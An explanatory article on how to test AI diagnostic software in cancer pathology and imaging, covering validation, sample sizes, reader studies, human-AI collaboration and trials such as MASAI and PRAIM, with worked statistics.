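A bright tile does not necessarily contain cancer. The weights add up to 1 on every slide, so even on a healthy slide some tiles receive more weight than others, and they may look just as bright as cancerous tiles if the program rescales the colours for each slide. The weight also does not show whether the tile raised or lowered the score. The map does not identify the feature that mattered either, and would look the same whether the classifier responded to abnormal nuclei or to a stain that one laboratory applies more heavily.

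Dark areas can also mislead. If the encoder fails to distinguish a rare tumour from normal tissue, the tumour receives little weight and stays dark, and a pathologist who examined only the bright areas would miss it too. Developers can test whether a region affected the score by removing it and recalculating, but even a large change does not prove that the classifier used the region for a good medical reason.

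### Running the test

Developers should first lock the classifier's software version, image preparation and threshold so that nobody can adjust them in response to the results. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility*, set the thresholds for their model, BRAVE, on past cases and then applied them to new patients at three centres. On biopsies taken before surgery, BRAVE could have removed 76.9% of the negative cases from pathologists' review, with a negative predictive value of 0.953, meaning that about one in 21 of the cases it cleared was malignant. Xu and colleagues call this safe, but few pathology departments would accept that error rate for biopsies that nobody else was going to examine.

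The test also needs a reference standard, the best available answer for each case. For whether a biopsy contained cancer, Xu and colleagues used the pathologists' diagnosis. For molecular tests such as oestrogen-receptor status, they used the tumour removed at surgery. If the woman had received chemotherapy before surgery, they used the biopsy taken before treatment, because chemotherapy can change the tumour. Specialists often disagree on grade, so when the software is tested on grading, several pathologists should grade each case independently, without seeing the software's answer. Otherwise the reference would partly reflect the software under test, as it may have done in the English prostate study.

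External validation means testing the classifier on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. When BRAVE predicted oestrogen-receptor status from routinely stained biopsies, its AUC was 0.871 on the developers' own test cases and averaged 0.834 across seven other centres. For HER2 it fell from 0.824 to 0.796, and for the progesterone receptor it rose from 0.773 to 0.800. These changes are modest, but the performance of other classifiers drops much more. HealthExec describes a program by Kiehl, Kuntz and colleagues that used slides to predict whether colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. Its AUC was 0.71 in the original test, and its accuracy fell steeply on 582 patients from a public archive. A simpler prediction from clinical data remained about as accurate on the same patients.

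A classifier can work well on average but badly for some groups, so investigators should report results separately by hospital, scanner, tumour size and type, and by patient characteristics such as age and, for skin lesions, skin colour. Xu and colleagues checked BRAVE on biopsies with too little tissue and found an AUC of 0.841, against 0.835 for all cases at that hospital. But the 95% confidence interval for these biopsies ran from 0.724 to 0.933, so accuracy could still be substantially lower for them. To isolate the effect of a scanner, investigators can scan the same slides on two machines and compare the scores, which rules out differences between patients.

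The published report has to contain enough detail for others to judge all this. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends an existing standard for studies of diagnostic tests. It has 40 items, of which 14 are new for AI and four are revised, according to *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows the guideline. Investigators must, for instance, state the software's intended use and how it fits into the clinical workflow. A hospital can use the list to see what a study leaves out, but a study can report every item and still be weak.

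### Why a test can flatter the software

Two slides from one tumour share features of that tumour and of the laboratory that stained them. If one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the classifier can succeed partly by matching them. Developers avoid this by assigning each patient to one set before dividing the slides or tiles, as Wang and colleagues did. Combined public collections can also contain the same patient twice, so the kidney classifier's developers removed repeated patients from its external set. With a pretrained model, the test slides may also be in the encoder's training data. Cai and colleagues used hospital slides that were not in the public pretraining data.

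An easy mix of cases can raise a classifier's test result. For example, a classifier that finds 98% of large tumours and 60% of small ones has a sensitivity of about 0.90 if 80% of the cancers in the test are large. In a clinic where only 40% are large, the same classifier's sensitivity falls to about 0.75. Tests that compare advanced cancers with plainly healthy tissue have a similar weakness, since clinicians mostly need help with the cases in between.

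A classifier may also learn to recognise which hospital a slide came from. Suppose a cancer centre and a general hospital each supply 100 slides, 80% of them malignant at the centre and 20% at the general hospital. Their scanners give the images slightly different colours. A program that labelled every slide from the centre's scanner as malignant and the rest as benign would reach a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 without using any information about the tumour. It would be useless within either hospital, because it would give every slide the same answer. Investigators can detect this problem by calculating the results for each hospital separately. External validation usually reveals it too, unless the cancers and benign cases in the external set also come from different places.

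### How many cancers a test needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of people with cancer in the study. For a 95% confidence interval, the usual approximation is:

n = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin²

To estimate a sensitivity of 0.90 to within 0.05, a study needs 3.84 × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05², or about 139 cancers. Finding that many requires about 700 lesions in a clinic where 20% of lesions are malignant, or more than 23,000 people in a screening programme with 6 cancers per 1,000 people. Halving the margin to 0.025 would quadruple these numbers.

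The 139 cancers are enough for one overall estimate. A hospital that wants the same precision for a group that makes up a tenth of the cancers needs about 1,390 cancers in total, or a study that deliberately recruits more of that group. The formula also assumes that cases are independent. Pathology-o3's 48 positive Stanford slides came from at most 25 patients, so they provide less information than 48 slides from 48 patients would.

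Specificity needs the same calculation for people without the disease. The external set for the kidney classifier contained 85 clear cell carcinomas, the most common type of kidney cancer, and 26 other tumours. If the classifier correctly excluded 80% of those 26, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way.

The test of RADAR, a kidney cancer program from the University of Cambridge, shows that a perfect result can establish little when there are few cancers. Doctors normally investigate a suspicious kidney lesion with a CT scan that uses an injected dye. RADAR looks for tumours on scans without dye and estimates the probability that each lesion is cancer. Its developers trained it on about 1,300 pairs of scans, one with dye and one without. The Brighter Side of News' *Cambridge AI tool correctly identified 100% of kidney cancer cases* reports that they then ran it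 on scans from almost 4,000 people in the Yorkshire Kidney Screening Trial, which looked for kidney tumours in people attending lung screening. RADAR found all 13 confirmed cancers, and also a 2.3 cm mass that the trial's readers had missed.

The program found all 13 cancers, an observed sensitivity of 100%, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 75%. A program with a true sensitivity of 75% would still find all 13 in about one in 42 trials (0.75¹³ = 0.024), and one with a true sensitivity of 85% would do so in about one in eight. At the rate seen in this test, the developers would need about 43,000 people to reach 139 cancers. Kuusk, commenting on the trial, cites a lower yield of one confirmed kidney cancer per 402 people screened, which would raise the number to about 56,000.

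The test included plenty of people without cancer. SaluteLab's *Tumore del rene, l’IA lo trova sulla Tac senza contrasto* reports a specificity of up to 93.4%, or roughly 260 false alarms for 13 cancers. RADAR also flagged five benign tumours, which are hard to distinguish from cancer without contrast dye. Eight other lesions had no biopsy or operation to confirm what they were. RADAR flagged seven of them at the high-sensitivity threshold and four at the threshold meant to limit false alarms. The four it did not flag at the second threshold measured 18 mm or less.

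The uncertainty matters most for small tumours. The training scans came from patients awaiting surgery, whose tumours were probably larger and easier to see than those in a screening programme. In *Automated Small Kidney Cancer Detection in Non-Contrast Computed Tomography*, McGough, Buddenkotte and colleagues (2023) tested an earlier Cambridge program on 64 cases and found a sensitivity of 61.9% for small cancers. RADAR may well be better, but the two tests used different patients, and 13 cancers are too few to analyse by size.

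The Cambridge team estimates from simulations that screening would cost about 44% less if radiologists read only the scans that RADAR flagged. As in the Norwegian plan for mammograms, nobody would look at the remaining scans. The trial followed participants for one year, and a slow-growing kidney cancer that RADAR missed could take longer than that to cause symptoms.

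## Testing clinicians with and without the software

Software that is right more often than a clinician does not automatically improve the clinician's diagnoses. It helps only when the clinician replaces a wrong diagnosis with the software's correct one, and it does harm when the clinician abandons a correct diagnosis because the software gave a wrong one. How often each happens depends on how the clinician responds to the software, which a test of the software alone cannot measure.

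Researchers measure that response in a reader study, an experiment in which clinicians judge the same cases with and without the software.

### How a reader study works

The organisers collect cases with an established diagnosis and recruit several clinicians, known as readers. In the usual design, each reader judges every case twice, once unaided and once with the software's result, so a difficult case or a weak reader affects both readings equally. This paired comparison can detect a smaller difference than comparing two separate groups of readers.

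A reader may remember a case the second time, so the organisers show the cases in random order and leave a gap between the readings, commonly four weeks, called a washout period. In a crossover study, half of the readers start with the software and half without it, because practice would otherwise favour the later reading.

Some studies have no washout period. The reader gives an answer, sees the software's result immediately and may then revise the answer. This design suits software intended for use after the clinician's own reading, but people sometimes catch mistakes when they look again, so some corrections may not be due to the software.

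A study also needs enough readers. Two radiologists' readings of five hundred scans are little guide to how other radiologists would perform. Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, reviewed 34 reader studies and found a median of 5.5 readers (range 2 to 18). In the 23 studies whose results they could combine, average sensitivity rose from 0.67 without the software to 0.79 with it, and specificity from 0.82 to 0.87. However, there were concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies, and the confidence intervals with and without the software overlapped.

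### Counting rescued and misled readings

Average accuracy hides the mistakes that the software causes, because the mistakes it corrects offset them. Counting four outcomes is more informative: the reader was right both with and without the software, wrong both times, wrong alone but right with the software (rescued), or right alone but wrong with it (misled).

Cai and colleagues report all four counts for LitePath, their small pathology model. Four pathologists looked at 120 lung tumours and decided whether each had started in the lung or spread there from another organ. They read every case twice, four weeks apart, once with LitePath and once without. One junior and one senior pathologist used LitePath in the first reading, and the other junior and senior pathologists used it in the second.

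| Pathologist | Stayed right | Rescued | Misled | Stayed wrong | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with LitePath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior 1 | 85 | 25 | 9 | 1 | 78.3% | 91.7% |
| Junior 2 | 84 | 27 | 8 | 1 | 76.7% | 92.5% |
| Senior 1 | 109 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 92.5% | 97.5% |
| Senior 2 | 111 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 94.2% | 98.3% |
| All readings | 389 | 67 | 21 | 3 | 85.4% | 95.0% |

There was about one misled reading for every three rescued. Only these changed readings show whether the software made a difference. If LitePath had no effect, each of Senior 2's nine changed readings would be equally likely to be rescued or misled, and a split at least as uneven as 7 to 2 would occur about 18% of the time. The juniors' results are much harder to explain by chance. The 480 pairs of readings are not independent, though, because one misleading result can affect all four pathologists.

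Some of these changes probably had nothing to do with LitePath. Pathologists also change their minds unaided, as they did when they scored the same lung samples on two different days. A second unaided reading of the same cases would show how many changes to expect without the software.

Xu and colleagues ran a similar crossover study of BRAVE, their breast pathology model, with four junior and four senior pathologists. They report balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) and include the software's result when used alone on each task.

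| Task | Cases | Pathologists alone | Pathologists with BRAVE | BRAVE alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer on a biopsy | 100 | 0.884 | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| Cancer on a frozen section | 100 | 0.900 | 0.959 | 0.955 |
| No cancer left after chemotherapy | 39 | 0.870 | 0.918 | 0.878 |

On the biopsies, BRAVE was right every time, yet about 20 of the 800 assisted readings were wrong. The pathologists would have done better by always accepting its answer. On the chemotherapy task, pathologists using BRAVE did better than either the pathologists or BRAVE alone, but that result comes from 39 cases, and the improvement over unaided reading was barely statistically significant (P = 0.048).

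The biopsy result also does not show how often pathologists would notice a cancer that BRAVE had missed, the most dangerous kind of error. BRAVE cleared some malignant biopsies when tested on new patients, but it made no errors on the 100 in the reader study. In the frozen-section task, where BRAVE did make errors, it helped pathologists correct 8.7% of readings and misled them on 2.1%.

Agreement between the pathologists on biopsies also rose, from a kappa of 0.556 to 0.876. They had all seen the same software output, so agreement would have risen somewhat even if the output had been wrong.

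### The University College London brain tumour study

Few reader studies test an arrangement in which the clinician advises and the software makes the final decision. *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025), a preprint from University College London, tests both this arrangement and the usual one, in which the software advises and the clinician decides.

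Staff often inject gadolinium during MRI scans of brain tumours. This contrast agent brightens parts of some tumours on the images, an effect called enhancement. Some patients are allergic to gadolinium or have kidney failure, and doctors prefer to limit its use in children who need many scans. Ruffle and colleagues therefore asked whether radiologists and software could predict enhancement from scans taken without gadolinium.

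Eleven consultant radiologists from six London hospitals, with 5 to 20 years of experience, each read 100 cases. Half of the tumours enhanced on a later contrast scan, which the radiologists never saw. For each case they judged whether the tumour would enhance, yes or no, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. The software, trained on scans from 9,980 other patients, outlined any area that it predicted would enhance.

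| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 0.798 | 0.515 | 0.698 | 0.658–0.739 |
| Radiologist with the software | 0.893 | 0.567 | 0.743 | 0.711–0.775 |
| Software alone | 0.920 | 0.727 | 0.824 | 0.774–0.874 |
| Software given the radiologist's view | 0.910 | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.791–0.891 |

The average of the radiologists' sensitivity and specificity does not exactly match the balanced accuracy listed beside them, possibly because the team calculated the figures by different methods. The four arrangements rank in the same order whichever figure is used.

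With the software's help, the radiologists closed only about a third of the gap between their own accuracy and the software's. Eight of the eleven improved, one stayed the same and two became slightly worse. Average reading time fell from 46 to 31 seconds per case.

Even this modest improvement may be overstated. The radiologists always read the cases unaided first, then again with the software in the same week. Ruffle and colleagues chose this order so that nobody would remember the software's prediction during the unaided reading, but memory and practice could account for some of the gain in accuracy and speed.

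In the reversed arrangement, a formula started with the software's prediction and combined it with the radiologist's answer and stated confidence. The radiologist could not overrule the result. The team designed the formula to bring in the radiologist's view when the software was uncertain. They chose the weight given to that view using one part of the data and measured accuracy on another.

For every 1,000 scans, half of them with enhancement, adding the radiologist's view to the software's would remove about 26 false alarms and add 5 missed cases. Ruffle and colleagues conclude that software supported by a radiologist offers patients the greatest benefit, but the evidence for preferring it to the software alone is weak. Balanced accuracy rose by only 0.017, and the two confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Overlap doesn't rule out a real difference when both results come from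 the same cases, but a difference this small needs confirmation on new ones. The intervals are also hard to interpret, because on every measure the software's interval extends exactly 0.05 either side of the estimate.

A hospital copying this design would depend on the software's confidence score being lower when the software might be wrong. According to the preprint, the score was at its maximum in every case the software got wrong on its own. If the hospital used that score to decide when to consult the radiologist, it would never ask the radiologist about those cases.

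### Why the team can do worse than the software

Simple arithmetic shows how a clinician can benefit from software and still be less accurate than it is. Suppose the clinician is right in 80% of cases and the software in 90%, that their errors are independent and that each case has two possible answers. Out of 1,000 cases:

- both are right in 720
- only the software is right in 180
- only the clinician is right in 80
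- both are wrong in 20.

If the clinician accepts the software's answer in 60% of the 180 cases where only the software is right, and in 30% of the 80 where only the clinician is right, 108 wrong readings are corrected and 24 right ones become wrong. The team is then right in 800 + 108 − 24 = 884 of the 1,000 cases, or 88.4%, compared with 80% for the clinician alone and 90% for the software alone.

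| Useful corrections accepted | Harmful corrections accepted | Rescued | Misled | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 108 | 48 | 86.0% |
| 60% | 30% | 108 | 24 | 88.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 180 | 80 | 90.0% |
| 60% | 5% | 108 | 4 | 90.4% |
| 80% | 30% | 144 | 24 | 92.0% |

In this example, a clinician must accept useful corrections at a higher rate than harmful ones to do better than the software. A clinician who accepts 30% of harmful corrections would have to accept at least 69% of the useful ones to match it. Even perfect judgement would bring the team only to 98%, because nothing prompts the clinician to reconsider the 20 cases in which both are wrong.

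This is difficult because the clinician has to judge the software's answer when the two disagree. If the right answer were easy to see, they would often have agreed. More accurate software makes it even harder for the clinician to improve on its answers by overruling it, because the software is wrong in a smaller share of the disagreements.

### Evidence from other fields

The same pattern appears across a wide range of tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. On average, the combinations performed better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23).

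Results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment in the review tested people on two tasks, with software that was 73% accurate at both. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the software. They recognised fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time alone and 69% with the software, still below the software's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the software.

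More recent experiments leave the size of the loss uncertain. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss in studies from 2022–23. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found a loss again in *AutoAnalysis*, which examined 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects allowed the second comparison. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

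In the 2026 analysis, results were better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. In pathology, for example, software could count Ki67-stained cells while the pathologist decides the grade. The better results may have other causes, because these experiments could have differed from the rest in other ways.

Few of these experiments involved cancer, and participants ranged from doctors to people recruited online. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a clinician does in cancer diagnosis. Where the software is more accurate than the clinician, this arrangement may therefore be less accurate than the software alone. A hospital has reason to ask how accurate the software is alone on the same cases, to see how much the clinician's decisions add or take away. The experiments don't establish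 that it should remove the clinician, who may know the patient's history and can order another test.

Studies of cancer imaging do not always find that clinicians read scans better with software than without it. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of cancer detection on layered breast X-rays, found no significant improvement for either junior or senior radiologists when they used the software.

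### Which clinicians benefit

Inexperienced readers often appear to gain the most accuracy in percentage points. In the lung study, the juniors' accuracy rose by 13 to 16 points and the seniors' by 4 to 5, because the juniors had far more errors to correct. The seniors benefited just as much in relative terms, as all four pathologists made between 62% and 71% fewer errors with LitePath. In the breast study, errors fell by about 59% among juniors and 52% among seniors.

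Years of experience don't reliably predict which clinicians will benefit from the software. In *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a study of lung cancer on CT, a radiologist with 26 years of experience improved significantly, but a colleague with 15 years did not. The colleague was more accurate unaided, so had less room to improve. Two readers are too few to establish a rule, but starting accuracy may matter more than seniority.

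In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays and found that experience did not reliably predict who benefited. Ruffle and colleagues found that the more experienced of their eleven radiologists were more accurate when using the software. They argue that experience matters more on difficult, specialised tasks, but their sample is too small to establish this.

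Results for individual clinicians are also uncertain. A radiologist whose true accuracy is 70% could, by chance, score from about 61% to 79% on 100 cases. One who scores low by chance in the unaided session will probably do better in the next, with or without the software. A hospital that wants to know which of its clinicians benefit would need to test each of them on many more cases than most reader studies provide.

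### What a reading session cannot show

Reader studies usually include a much higher proportion of cancer cases than a clinic does. One chest X-ray study in the review by Zhao and colleagues used 600 images with lung cancer and 200 normal ones. Including more cancer cases saves time, but it can change the balance of benefit and harm.

Suppose software raises a clinician's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.90 and lowers specificity from 0.90 to 0.87. In a study of 100 malignant and 100 benign lesions, the clinician finds 10 more cancers and raises 3 more false alarms, so overall accuracy rises from 85% to 88.5%. In a clinic where 50 of 1,000 lesions are malignant, the clinician finds 5 more cancers and raises about 29 more false alarms, so accuracy falls from 89.5% to 87.2%. This trade-off may still be worthwhile. Clinicians who expect many cancers in a study may also call more cases positive than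 they would at work.

The conditions are artificial in other ways. The pathologists in the breast study had only the routinely stained slides, whereas at work they could also order another stain or ask a colleague. Their mistakes harmed nobody, and they knew that researchers would check their answers, so some may have been more careful than usual and others less.

Clinicians' behaviour also changes as they get used to the software. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists who used software to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. They rejected 30% of its positive results at first and 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of them and others almost none. Rejections may have fallen because radiologists learned when the software was right, or because they checked it less carefully, which is a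 sign of automation bias. A study lasting a few weeks is too short to detect that change. Only trials that follow patients can show whether a more accurate reading leads to better treatment.

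## Testing the whole arrangement on patients

American clinics once adopted mammography software that did not make diagnosis more accurate, even though a radiologist stayed in charge. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marked suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. In early tests, it marked many cancers that radiologists had overlooked. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first product in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, soon paid extra for its use. Within about ten years, radiologists were using CAD on most US screening mammograms.

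*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 43 American centres, seven of which introduced CAD. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but chance could explain that increase. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) covered newer, digital mammograms from more than 320,000 women. Radiologists found about 4.1 cancers per 1,000 examinations whether or not they used CAD.

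Neither study was randomised, so differences between clinics or patients may have affected the results. Even so, CAD had been on the market for 17 years by 2015, and nobody had shown that it benefited women.

### From silent trial to follow-up

Researchers can introduce newer software in stages, so that they find its faults before many patients depend on it.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
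|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The software runs on current patients, but the people treating them do not see its results | Accuracy and technical reliability in a working hospital | How clinicians would respond |
| Supervised use | Clinicians see the results and make the decisions | Which diagnoses change, and how much time and testing the work takes | Whether the software caused the changes |
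| Randomised trial | Chance determines which patients' clinicians use the software | The effect of the whole arrangement compared with usual care | Effects that appear later or in other places |
| Follow-up | Investigators record later cancers, treatment and deaths | Whether patients benefited | Often little, but it can take many years |

Two reporting guidelines help readers judge such studies. DECIDE-AI (2022), which covers early supervised use, asks investigators to describe how clinicians used the software, how often they departed from its advice and what went wrong. CONSORT-AI (2020) extends the standard rules for reporting randomised trials. Investigators must name the software version, say how staff handled poor or missing images, explain how the output contributed to decisions and analyse the errors. Without these details, a hospital that wants to buy the software may be unable to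 reproduce the arrangement tested in the trial.

### A silent trial in lung cancer

*Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model for lung cancer biomarker detection* (Campanella, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a silent trial of a classifier called EAGLE at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. EAGLE estimates from a routinely stained slide whether a lung adenocarcinoma, the most common form of lung cancer, has a mutation in the EGFR gene. Certain drugs target tumours with this mutation, so doctors usually wait to find out whether a tumour has it before starting treatment.

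Full genetic sequencing takes two to three weeks, so the hospital also runs a rapid test that takes about two days but uses up tissue. In up to a quarter of cases, the rapid test leaves too little tissue for sequencing.

EAGLE could make some of these rapid tests unnecessary. The laboratory would treat a tumour as negative for the time being if its score were below a low threshold, and as positive if it were above a high one. Only samples with scores in between would need the rapid test. Doctors would still need sequencing to confirm a positive result and choose the drug.

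The team chose three pairs of thresholds using earlier cases, then ran EAGLE for four months in 2024 on 197 new samples from primary lung tumours. Its AUC was 0.890, and half of its results were ready within 44 minutes. The laboratory could have avoided 43% of the rapid tests with the least cautious thresholds, as expected from the earlier cases, but only 18% with the most cautious ones, below the expected 25%.

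Negative results from the combined process would have been right 96–97% of the time, compared with about 95% for the rapid test alone in past cases. But for the least conservative thresholds, the 95% confidence interval ran from 93.0% to 99.2%, so as many as one in 14 negative results could be wrong, and those patients might start on the wrong treatment.

Every sample in the analysis was sequenced, whatever EAGLE predicted, so the investigators could check its negative results as thoroughly as its positive ones. That is harder in a silent trial of screening software. If only the software flags a woman's mammogram, nobody recalls her, and it may take years to learn whether she had cancer.

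Silent trials can reveal practical faults in screening software before radiologists rely on it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography software ran silently on 9,266 cases at 12 NHS sites. The data from these sites differed enough from the earlier test data that the software's threshold needed resetting.

No patient at Memorial Sloan Kettering missed a rapid test because of EAGLE, so the trial can't show whether doctors would act on EAGLE's results, whether saving tissue would make sequencing succeed more often, or whether patients would get the right drug sooner. Campanella and colleagues say that answering these questions would require a trial in which EAGLE's predictions guide treatment.

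The results also apply only to primary tumours. In earlier testing, EAGLE's AUC on metastases was about 0.75. *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction in Lung Cancer* reports an AUC of 0.83 among 1,759 patients at another American centre. About 40% of the slides there did not come from the primary tumour, which could explain some of the drop, but accuracy also varied with patients' ancestry.

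### Supervised use in prostate pathology

The English prostate study, Articulate Pro, tested the program Paige Prostate while pathologists reported on current patients. Few studies have tested tumour characterisation software this way. According to *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology*, NICE had judged the evidence for Paige Prostate low to moderate in 2021 and wanted studies of UK patients.

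Browning and colleagues introduced the program in stages. They first recorded how pathologists worked without it. After a short pilot, pathologists at two hospitals recorded a diagnosis for each of 386 cases before looking at the software's output. If the output differed from their diagnosis in a way that might affect treatment, they ordered another stain or asked a colleague before signing the report. In the last phase, pathologists at all three hospitals could consult the software at any time.

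The pathologists changed 21 of the 386 reports (5.4%) after seeing the output, 19 of them on grade. Local boards that included a urologist or oncologist judged that five of the changes (1.3% of reports) could have affected care. In one case, a higher grade ruled out active surveillance, and the man had his prostate removed. In another, a biopsy first recorded as benign turned out to contain a small low-grade cancer, and the man went on to active surveillance.

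These changes added a lot of work. The protocol required pathologists to resolve disagreements in 142 of the 386 cases, more than a third. The third hospital abandoned this phase after 11 cases because it took too much time.

Some of the benefit may have come from looking at the case again. In ten of the 19 grade changes, the final grade matched neither the pathologist's original grade nor the software's. Twice the software suggested a higher grade but the review ended with a lower one. A colleague's routine review might have led to some of the same corrections, but the study did not test a second pathologist's review without the software.

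The missed low-grade cancer also shows how software can affect a supposedly unaided diagnosis. The pathologist had seen the suspicious spot and considered ordering a stain to check it, but recorded the case as benign, expecting the software to flag the spot if it needed staining. Without the software, the pathologist might have ordered the stain. Crediting the software with catching this cancer would therefore exaggerate its contribution.

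The study also compared the last phase with ordinary reporting. At the hospital with the most cases, the share needing extra stains fell from 38.9% to 24.1%, and it fell by similar amounts at the other two. Reports were ready about 30 hours sooner at the first hospital, but there was no statistically significant change at the others. The pathologists had gained experience in the meantime, and the team at one hospital had partly changed, so the software may not explain all of the difference. Fewer stains are an improvement only if the diagnoses remain correct, and no independent panel checked them.

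In the University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026), the lead author says the study provides vital evidence for introducing AI safely and effectively across the NHS. The study shows that three specialist hospitals could use the program in routine work, but not that the men did better. Browning and colleagues say showing that would take five to ten years of follow-up. Davis reported in *The Guardian* in January 2026 that a separate three-year study will test the ArteraAI prognostic score on biopsies from more than 4,000 men.

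### A large study without randomisation

Studies within screening programmes can include far more people. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software tagged low-risk examinations as normal. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the software rated highly suspicious, it showed an alert prompting them to reconsider. Among the 260,739 women in the software group, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to the diagnosis of 204 cancers. They also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal.

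Radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the software and could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some used the software to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. As a result, the two groups of women were not comparable. The investigators learned of this during the study and had to replace their original analysis.

The new analysis accounted for which radiologists had read each examination and whether the software had tagged it as normal. It gave the most weight to examinations that radiologists were about equally likely to read with or without the software.

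| Per 1,000 women | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with the software (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and made slightly fewer recalls. The adjustment more than doubled the difference in cancers found and reversed the difference in recalls. Eisemann and colleagues got similar results with several other methods, which is reassuring. But if radiologists also had unrecorded reasons for choosing the software, no statistical method could fully correct for them. Some of the investigators worked for Vara, which makes the software.

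### The Swedish randomised trial

MASAI, a trial at four Swedish screening sites, avoided this problem by choosing at random how radiologists would read each woman's mammogram. It enrolled 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and analysed all but 19 of them. When its final results appeared, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

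In the control group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial compared this whole arrangement with ordinary double reading, so it can't show how much of any benefit came from the marks and how much from the sorting by risk score.

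Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, reported the cancers found at screening and the number of readings. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the software group, which is close to the largest reduction possible if a radiologist still reads every woman's mammogram.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Readers missed some that were visible on the earlier mammogram, while others grew quickly afterwards. Investigators had to follow the women for up to two years to count these cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the rates, and Lund University's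 *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

| | With the software | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### Why this is not a proven 12% reduction

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, so it tested whether the new arrangement was worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. This design made sense because an arrangement that needs far fewer readings is useful even if it only matches double reading. The investigators set the margin at 20%, so they had to rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 1.20 times that of the control group. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about one additional interval cancer for every 2,800 women.

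The ratio of the two rates is:

(82 / 53,043) / (93 / 52,872) = 0.88

The usual approximation for its 95% confidence interval depends almost entirely on the number of interval cancers:

0.88 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)) = 0.65 to 1.18

The upper limit, 1.18, is below 1.20, so the trial showed non-inferiority. It did not show that the software reduced interval cancers, because that would require the whole interval to lie below 1, and it extends from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The p-value was 0.41, which means that if the software had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about four times in ten. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the same uncertainty in absolute terms, from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more.

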